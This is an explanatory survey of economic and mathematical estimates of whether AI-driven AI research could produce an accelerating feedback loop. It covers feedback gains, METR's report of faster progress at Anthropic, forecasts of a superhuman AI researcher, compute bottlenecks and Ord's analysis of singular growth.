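Jones's equation adds up all research effort as if it were all the same kind. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy research centre GovAI, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

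Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. Each has its own return to research effort, and acceleration requires both returns to exceed 1.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. When AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI time raises total research at most 5.9-fold, given the ease of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, because people still have to do the other half. The limit is about 370-fold when AI can do 90% of the tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

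For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving the most weight to the fall in the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability. He estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from larger training runs, he gets a return of 3.45.

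Tadepalli then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The result also depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

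The capability estimate seems the more optimistic of the two. It comes from 96 tasks with clear goals, and METR's newer results show AI doing worse on work that needs judgement. If much of the remaining work needs judgement, AI will take it over more slowly than time horizons suggest. The model also covers only cognitive work and leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### A gain of about 0.6

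Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain more directly, by multiplying three responses round the loop:

feedback gain = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

The analysis sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimates, from the index's relation to training compute, that a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score by 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, one extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

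The observed figure is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, and 9 × 0.065 gives a gain of 0.585.

A gain of 0.585 is below the threshold, but by the formula for a subcritical pile it still multiplies the effect of outside effort by 1/(1 − 0.585), or 2.4. If training compute is fixed, algorithms eventually improve 2.4 times as fast as they would without feedback. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the same factor applies to effective compute and therefore to the overall pace of progress.

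As Cotra describes it, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A company could meet this threshold while its feedback gain stayed well below 1.

The pace at a single moment is a poor guide to the gain, because feedback takes time to build up. The next table uses the growth equation to compare two hypothetical loops. In both, the return to research is 1, efficiency would grow threefold a year without help from AI, and training compute grows fourfold. The loops differ in their gain and in λ. A lower λ makes a loop respond more slowly.

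| Time since the feedback began | Overall pace, gain 0.6 and λ = 1 | Overall pace, gain 1.1 and λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 5.7 |

After a year, both loops have nearly doubled the pace. The loop below the threshold has already done most of its speeding up, while the other has barely started. When the feedback began also matters, because a loop with a gain of 1.1 and a λ of 1 would reach the same pace in about five months.

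The estimate of 0.585 is also very uncertain. The next table recalculates it with different inputs, taking uplifts from the studies of AI research and efficiency growth from Epoch AI's best guess.

| Assumptions | Feedback gain | Long-run pace relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift of 4, efficiency grows threefold a year | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Uplift of 2.5 | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| Uplift of 1.5 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
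| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 | Keeps rising |
| Uplift of 2.5 and efficiency grows tenfold a year | 0.80 | 5 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, so total research effort must have risen by less. But 9% per point is an average since early 2025, and they expect the recent figure to be higher because better models have been adding more to research than earlier ones.

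A second way to estimate how research effort responds to capability is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the same one. Even at the favourable end of older estimates of that value, the gain could reach 1 only if running AI took more than half of the whole research budget. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but it did not give the starting level.

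A gain above 1 may not last, either. Suppose training depends on two processes that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues describe such episodes as growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and to help less in designing new architectures.

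### What the doubling at Anthropic adds

The calibration came out in September 2026, two months before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. A week after METR's report, Tom Davidson, who worked on several of the estimates of the return to research, responded in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He separates how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating with compute fixed. He moved strongly towards an earlier date for automation, but only moderately towards continued acceleration.

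He divides the loop into three stages. In the first, more capable models supply more research labour. This link looks much stronger to him than before, because a moderate rise in ECI coincided with a large rise in labour. In the second, extra labour adds to total research effort. He changed his view of this link only a little. A twofold speed-up without faster compute growth rules out the strictest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but shortages could still appear later. In the third, research effort produces more capable models. He now thinks this link is slightly stronger too, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, as it did with reinforcement learning.

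Davidson argues that people who doubt the first stage should revise their view of the third stage more, because something must explain the faster progress. His argument holds if outside inputs stayed on trend. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments than usual, progress would have sped up even if no stage of the loop was stronger than people thought.

He concludes that it "still could go either way". He expects progress to become two to three times faster once AI fully automates AI research, even if it doesn't accelerate after that.

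Anthropic staff's estimates of uplift rose from fourfold in March 2026 to about twelvefold in October, which allows a rough estimate of the gain. The ECI scores of leading models had earlier risen by 20 points in 14 months, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If scores rose twice as fast between March and October, they rose by another 20 points, and uplift grew by 5.6% per point. That implies a gain of only 0.36 if the return to research is 1. If scores rose at the old pace, uplift grew by 11.6% per point, which implies a gain of 0.75. So even the highest reports of uplift don't require a gain above 1, although a return to research of 2 would double both figures and raise the second to 1.5.

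### A forecast that missed

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had published detailed predictions less than three months before METR's report. Its original model used METR's time horizons to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that nobody knew what time horizon AI would need to reach that point, and that people disagreed about whether horizons would grow faster than exponentially.

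They preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It subtracts 1 from that speed-up and assumes the remainder grows exponentially, so a twofold speed-up becomes threefold after one doubling period and fivefold after two. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, put the speed-up at 2 in August but thought it could be as low as 1.04.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. In August he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world, if it could have only one of the two. All of the update's contributors now expect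 one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They based this on several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
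| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the August model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so a forecast of 2027 requires only that the recent pace continue, not that the gain exceed 1. The fourth method is more directly relevant to the gain. If each ECI point adds more to research than the one before, the 9% average understates the loop's current strength, and the gain could rise above 1 even if it is well below 1 now.

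The filtered model gives the earliest date and is the hardest to trust. The few runs that match METR's estimate are by construction the fast ones, and a model that gave the outcome such a low probability may have the wrong structure. If someone in August had put the chance of a wrong structure at 10%, and thought a better model would have given the speed-up a 50% chance, they should raise that 10% to 58% after seeing the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the forecast error but could not reach firm conclusions.

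The measurement may be wrong instead. METR considered a pace of 1.3 plausible, and most of a speed-up that small would not have been surprising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

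### How much of the speed-up is feedback?

Tadepalli first accepted METR's findings and then grew more sceptical. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause but did not rule out compute for experiments. By a formula he takes from Greenblatt, twice the usual amount of experiment compute would raise the overall pace 1.24-fold with no change in labour uplift. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly did buy more experiment compute, because experiments become more valuable when researchers work faster. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he calculates that if a company expands its research compute in step with AI uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

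This argument relies on inference from Anthropic's incentives, since the company hasn't published its spending on experiments. It also mostly shifts the feedback to a different loop rather than removing it. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, the purchase is part of the slower loop that runs through money. The software loop's gain would then be lower than METR's attribution suggests, but the whole system's gain might not be.

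Tadepalli also doubts the reports of large uplifts. In Greenblatt's formula, research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic could lose 91% of its experiment compute and still produce as much research as it would without AI, since 7^(0.55/0.45) is about 11. After allowing for duplicated work in large teams, the same speedup implies that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. Tadepalli suspects that few Anthropic researchers would agree to either trade.

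OpenAI put a similar question to its own staff. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its people, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace by only 10–12%. He expects the true effect to be slightly higher. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so it measures recent gains rather than the full uplift from AI. But asking people what they would give up probably limits exaggeration better than asking them for a multiple.

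He also objects that METR measured progress on well-specified research tasks, and faster progress on those doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts at everything. Yet the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. His doubt is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which an AI that gets better at improving algorithms can sustain its own feedback loop while its wider abilities lag behind, for instance because data from other fields is scarce.

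Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose latest models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic on public benchmarks. If a company's own AI were already the main source of its progress, the leader should have moved further ahead. The companies' internal models may be further apart than their public ones, and a follower can copy published ideas. Still, the narrowing gap is evidence against the gain having been far above 1 for long. It is much weaker evidence against a gain of 0.6, which would speed up a company's progress without giving it a lead that keeps growing on its own.

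## Could a shortage of computing power hold the feedback below the threshold?

Most estimates of the feedback gain treat it as fixed, but it could fall as AI takes over more of the research. Research needs experimental compute, the computing power used to test new methods, as well as labour. If AI supplied a thousand times as much research labour while the stock of chips stayed the same, much of that labour might be idle until experiments finished.

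### How scarce compute lowers the gain

Economists describe this problem with a constant-elasticity production function. If labour and experimental compute carry equal weight, it is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here R is research effort, L is labour and K is experimental compute, all set to 1 at the start. As in Kwa's analysis of coding, σ measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, research effort therefore can't exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

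| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | About 30 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No ceiling |

The rows barely differ when labour doubles, but they are very far apart by the time it has grown a thousandfold.

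The feedback gain falls long before research effort reaches its ceiling. If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run 1% more AI researchers, the gain is the return to research multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort that 1% more labour brings. With equal weights, that percentage starts at 0.5. If σ is 0.7, it drops to 0.27 once labour has grown tenfold and to 0.12 after a hundredfold increase. With a return to research of 2.5, the gain would start at 1.25, above the threshold of 1, and fall below it once labour had grown 2.6-fold.

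An elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling, but the gain can still be too low to sustain the loop. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending matches its weight in production, so 1% more labour alone would bring only a third of a per cent more research. This cuts their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55, which would make the estimate 1.04. The amounts of compute and staff that OpenAI's researchers would trade for newer models imply a weight of about 0.41, and so a gain of 0.78. Even if σ is 1, then, whether the loop sustains itself can depend on the weight given to labour.

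Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes a more pessimistic argument from Epoch AI. Economists estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, a software-only acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates from across the economy imply ceilings from 2 to 100 times the present pace, but none comes from AI research.

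### Two answers from the same firms

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for AI companies. They gathered 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Their method relies on relative prices. When wages rise compared with the price of compute, a firm that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee if it can. The size of that shift reveals the elasticity:

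log(K/H) = σ log(w/r) + a constant

where H is the number of employees, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to compute and the firm responds by doubling its compute per employee, σ is 1. If it can't change the mix at all, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu's first version measures compute in arithmetic operations and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Labour could then easily replace compute, so a shortage of compute would not limit the feedback. Their second version measures the number of experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest models, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

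The answers differ because the compute used to train the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If the price of an operation falls tenfold and training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment of fixed size costs a tenth as much, but one at the scale of the latest model costs ten times as much. Over the same period, the firms shifted their spending from wages to compute. If fixed-size experiments are the relevant ones, the firms were switching to an input that had become cheaper, so compute must be a good substitute for labour. If frontier-scale experiments are the relevant ones, the firms were spending more on an input that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

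The second case can apply even if researchers experiment on smaller models. If they can learn enough from models a thousandth the size of the largest one, they can run a thousand times as many experiments, but each experiment still needs more computing power as the largest model grows. The shortage eases only if researchers learn to extrapolate from models that are an ever smaller fraction of the largest one's size.

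The data can't establish which version is right. If the first were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate fell sharply. The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers its elasticity to 0.89, which implies a ceiling, though a high one of roughly 300-fold with equal weights.

The second version depends more heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may separate research from training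 differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) also describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, although researchers already make some predictions from very small models. The transformer supports this concern, because a small test would have understated its advantage.

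### Weak links and growth spurts

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies the estimates of the return to research, makes a broader argument about bottlenecks with Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They argue that production consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the scarcest task limits total output even if the output of some others is unlimited. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's example of a desktop computer, which has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

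Jones and Tonetti tested the idea on US economic history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Even so, if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit therefore came from automating more tasks rather than from improving the machines at tasks they already did. The figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks had been automated, a step they call "heroic".

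In their simulations, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth accelerates slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, the economy grows by 2.5% a year in 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. He gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though people still decide which matrix to invert.

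AI research may have fewer weak links than the economy as a whole, because it happens mostly on computers and AI companies have detailed records of their own work. In Tadepalli's model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, people always keep some tasks, but if AI takes over the rest fast enough, the limit on research rises faster than research approaches it. A shortage of compute for experiments is harder to overcome, because automating a researcher's job doesn't produce more chips.

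Weak links can also occur inside the training process. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, where AI can improve only one of two equally costly processes, the feedback weakens well before total efficiency has doubled. When the improved process has fallen to a ninth of its original cost, its share of the total cost has dropped from half to a tenth. Each further 1% improvement in that process then raises total efficiency by only a fifth as much as it did at the start, so a gain that started at 1.5 would be down to 0.3.

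Some processes also have natural limits. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast. Either kind of limit could end a growth spurt and bring the gain back below 1. Another could follow if AI learned to speed up a part that had been holding progress back.

### Getting more research from the same chips

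Forethought doubts that elasticities from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and a forecast for AI would have to extend them over several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over long periods, producers reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful, and measured elasticities come closer to 1. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise this way in days or weeks.

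More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments with the same computing power. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many at the same level of capability. But the number of frontier-scale experiments doesn't increase, because developers apply the same advance to their largest training runs and use the savings to train a more capable model.

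Forethought replies that the world can run fewer frontier-scale experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it is based on all the world's chips. Companies have acquired a growing share of those chips, so the leading laboratories may not have had to cut back on experiments nearly as much.

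Choosing experiments better could produce more progress from the same computing power. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers suggested that abundant AI labour could remove subtle bugs, stop unpromising runs early and set better priorities. They guessed that this might make progress 2 to 20 times faster with limited compute, but stressed how uncertain they were. If we treat those figures as ceilings and give labour and compute equal weight, they correspond to elasticities of 0.5 to 0.81. Forethought is more optimistic in its own analysis of compute bottlenecks. It considers a ceiling below a 10-fold speedup implausible and elasticities between 0.83 and 1 most likely, in which case shortages would matter little until labour had grown enormously.

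Some improvements, such as better software for letting a model use tools, need few large experiments. According to Forethought, the bottleneck argument fails if even one such route works. But such a route could also produce a growth spurt that soon ends.

Cotra calculated that algorithms at Anthropic must now be improving two to three times as fast as they would without AI. The strictest version of the argument, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, would limit them to twice the old pace. So Davidson seems right that a doubling without faster compute growth counts against strong bottlenecks, provided that Anthropic didn't greatly expand its experimental compute. An elasticity of 0.7 would still allow everything METR observed, but it would also reduce the gain later.

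### Making more chips

A shortage of compute would slow progress but might not stop it. If labour is abundant and σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Outside investment pays for most of that growth, but AI could also contribute to the supply of chips.

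Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways AI might ease a shortage of computing power. AI could design better chips, which existing factories would produce after some adaptation. Later, AI and robots could build and run the factories themselves, and mine the raw materials. The table gives the paper's very rough odds that each of these feedback loops would accelerate by itself once AI had automated the relevant work, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

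| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Possible increase in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and produce chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

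The odds of acceleration rise down the table as the delays lengthen. The odds for chip design are based on the industry's return to research of about 5. The inputs behind that figure included laboratories and equipment as well as people, so more thinking alone would achieve less. The odds for chip production are based on the argument that twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and robots. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip design together and 90% for all three loops.

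Because of these loops, a shortage of compute need not keep the gain below 1 permanently, but they don't restore the fast version of the feedback. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing arbitrarily, and predicts that this will dampen self-improvement. A company with more revenue can get chips sooner by outbidding others for existing ones, but the world's supply doesn't grow until manufacturers expand.

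### Experiments that could decide

The most direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare how much they improve their algorithms. Ho and Whitfill proposed randomised compute budgets in 2025, and Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such experiments among the data they wanted from AI companies, and called them expensive.

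They suggest two cheaper versions. One is to vary the amount of AI labour instead of hiring more people. The other is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey could reveal a severe bottleneck but could easily miss a milder one. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2. Few managers could detect such small differences in their team's progress, and a trial that doubled each team's staff would need a great many teams to measure them. AI labour makes a much larger increase possible. With a hundred times the labour, research effort would rise about twofold, tenfold or thirtyfold in the same three cases. The experimenters would have to fix the compute for experiments separately, because running the AI researchers also takes compute.

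A trial with small models could still give the wrong answer about the frontier, because teams with little compute might find methods that work at small scale but fail in larger models. Ho and Whitfill therefore also propose scaling experiments, which would test whether methods found in small training runs still help in large ones. If the ranking of methods stayed the same as the runs grew, Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic version would become much more credible. Testing this at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could do it.

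## Would feedback above the threshold mean an explosion, and could data show one coming?

In the growth equation behind most estimates of the feedback gain, a gain even slightly above 1 makes efficiency infinite by a definite date. Suppose the return to research is 1.2, researchers never duplicate one another's work (so λ is 1), and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 11% less time than the one before, so even an infinite number of doublings would take only 55 months in total. By contrast, a nuclear pile with a constant k above 1 grows only exponentially, so it would never reach infinity in a finite time.

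Hardly anyone expects efficiency to become infinite. But whether AI research would behave more like the equation or the pile affects how fast progress could become and what researchers should measure to anticipate rapid progress.

### Faster than exponential, yet never infinite

Economists usually describe the loop as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is a measure of AI's capability and k sets the initial pace. If r is 0, A rises in a straight line, and if r is ½, it rises as the square of time. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is singular, meaning that A rises hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date. In Jones's equation, with AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, r is above 1 whenever the return to research is above 1.

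In these models, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Toby Ord of Oxford University argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this follows from the choice of formula. His counterexample is growth at a rate proportional to A log A. The table compares a version of it with three powers of A. Each quantity starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year.

| Rate of improvement proportional to | 5 years | 9 years | 9.9 years | 20 years | 30 years |
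|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4 | 6.3 |
| A | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| A(1 + log A) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 595 | 194 million |
| A² | 2 | 10 | 100 | Infinite from year 10 | |

In the bottom row, the doublings take 5 years, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which add up to 10. In the row above, they take 5.3 years, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0. These times also shrink towards zero, but only about as fast as the terms of the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum grows without limit. Growth in that row therefore overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. In Ord's general test, if A improves at a rate f(A), the time it takes to climb from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range, and growth is singular only if the integral is finite.

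Growth of this kind could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Even Ray Kurzweil, a futurist closely associated with the technological singularity, thought A log A more plausible than powers of A above 1, since a finite world can hardly contain infinite knowledge. But the range of formulas between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and Ord would treat it as a minor point if feedback were really continuous.

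### Rounds and the time they take

In a differential equation, each tiny improvement in AI immediately contributes to the next. In practice, developers have to finish a model, tool or chip before they can use it in research. Ord therefore divides the feedback loop into rounds, each with its own gain and generation time.

If every round is equally long, growth can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gains. Only a finite number of rounds can end before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Suppose A starts at 1 and each six-month round adds A². The values run 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, the last after two and a half years. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after six months.

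Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before some date, and the gains add up to infinity. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows far faster than in the example above, but the growth isn't singular because the times add up to infinity. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The gains keep shrinking, but both conditions hold, and A reaches infinity within about 101 years.

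Pesce proposed tracking whether doubling times shrink. In the example where each round adds A², the doubling time falls from six months to about half a month within five rounds, while each round still takes six months. A doubling time that falls towards zero shows that growth is faster than exponential, but only generation times, meaning how long each round takes, can show whether growth could become infinite in a finite time.

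### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a model in 1985 in which the rounds do shrink fast enough. Computing speeds had been doubling every two years or so. If AI did the research behind each doubling, faster computers would mean faster researchers, and the next doubling would take half as long. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 and so on, and all would finish within 4 years. After ten doublings, computers would be 1,024 times as fast, and infinitely many more doublings would have to happen in the remaining day and a half.

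The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double with each one. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, they all fit into 3.3 years, but if it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

Ord lists several practical obstacles: chip research has needed ever more labour and capital, physics limits how fast a computer can be, and factories can't introduce new generations of chips arbitrarily quickly. Some of these matter more to the model than others. By Thorstad's figures for the chip industry, each doubling needed about 15% more research effort than the one before. If that were the only complication, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.15, 0.66 and so on, and the total would rise only from 4 years to 4.7.

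A minimum time per round would make the growth exponential, though still astonishingly fast. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast after four years instead of infinitely fast, and from there they speed up 16-fold a year.

### How short can a round get?

Little is known about real generation times in AI. Ord roughly estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing better pretraining takes months, and improving a scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps) can take seconds. Forethought's estimate of about three months to train a new model is consistent with Ord's figure for pretraining.

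Reinforcement learning after pretraining starts from an existing model, so a round of it can be shorter than one that includes pretraining. Ord gives no figure for how long such a round takes, but suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times for both stages. Release dates are a poor substitute because companies develop several models at once. Anthropic announced Mythos two months after Opus 4.6, but that doesn't mean Opus 4.6 designed Mythos in two months.

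A fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but Ord expects it to run out of them soon unless the model itself also improves. The fastest loops then still need the slow ones, which set the pace much as delayed neutrons do in a reactor.

He considers it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. In his sketch, human research first drives exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided each round still improves AI by the same proportion. Eventually AI approaches some ceiling and progress levels off. The hardware, the type of algorithm or the available training data might impose that ceiling long before AI reached any limit to intelligence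 itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first round takes six months, each round takes 10% less time than the one before, and none can take less than a month. The rounds get shorter for about 50 months. If each round doubles capability, AI becomes about 131,000 times as capable in that time, on whatever scale A uses. After that, capability doubles every month.

### What measurements can settle

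Studies of the feedback often summarise it as an elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of improvement that comes with 1% more capability. In the standard equation the elasticity is a constant, r, so one precise measurement could identify singular growth. Ord objects that nothing guarantees a constant elasticity. Whether growth is singular depends on returns over the whole range of capability, up to infinity, so high returns today may fade later, and faster growth later can make up for low returns today. Without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude singular growth.

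Even a very long record may not show whether infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite time. A million rounds last 14.4 years if the nth round takes 1/n years, and 13.5 years if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, but only the second series has a finite total. Ord gives a simpler example, in which some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If monthly growth kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would never reach infinity. Yet this growth is faster than exponential, and someone used to the standard equation would take it for a hyperbola.

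His other negative result holds even if the standard equation is correct. Near the threshold, small differences in r have huge consequences, and all measurements of AI are rough. The next table assumes that algorithmic efficiency initially grows threefold a year.

| r | Rise in efficiency after 3 years | Time until infinite efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17-fold | Never |
| 1 | 27-fold | Never |
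| 1.05 | 37-fold | 18 years |
| 1.1 | 55-fold | 9 years |
| 1.2 | 217-fold | 4.6 years |

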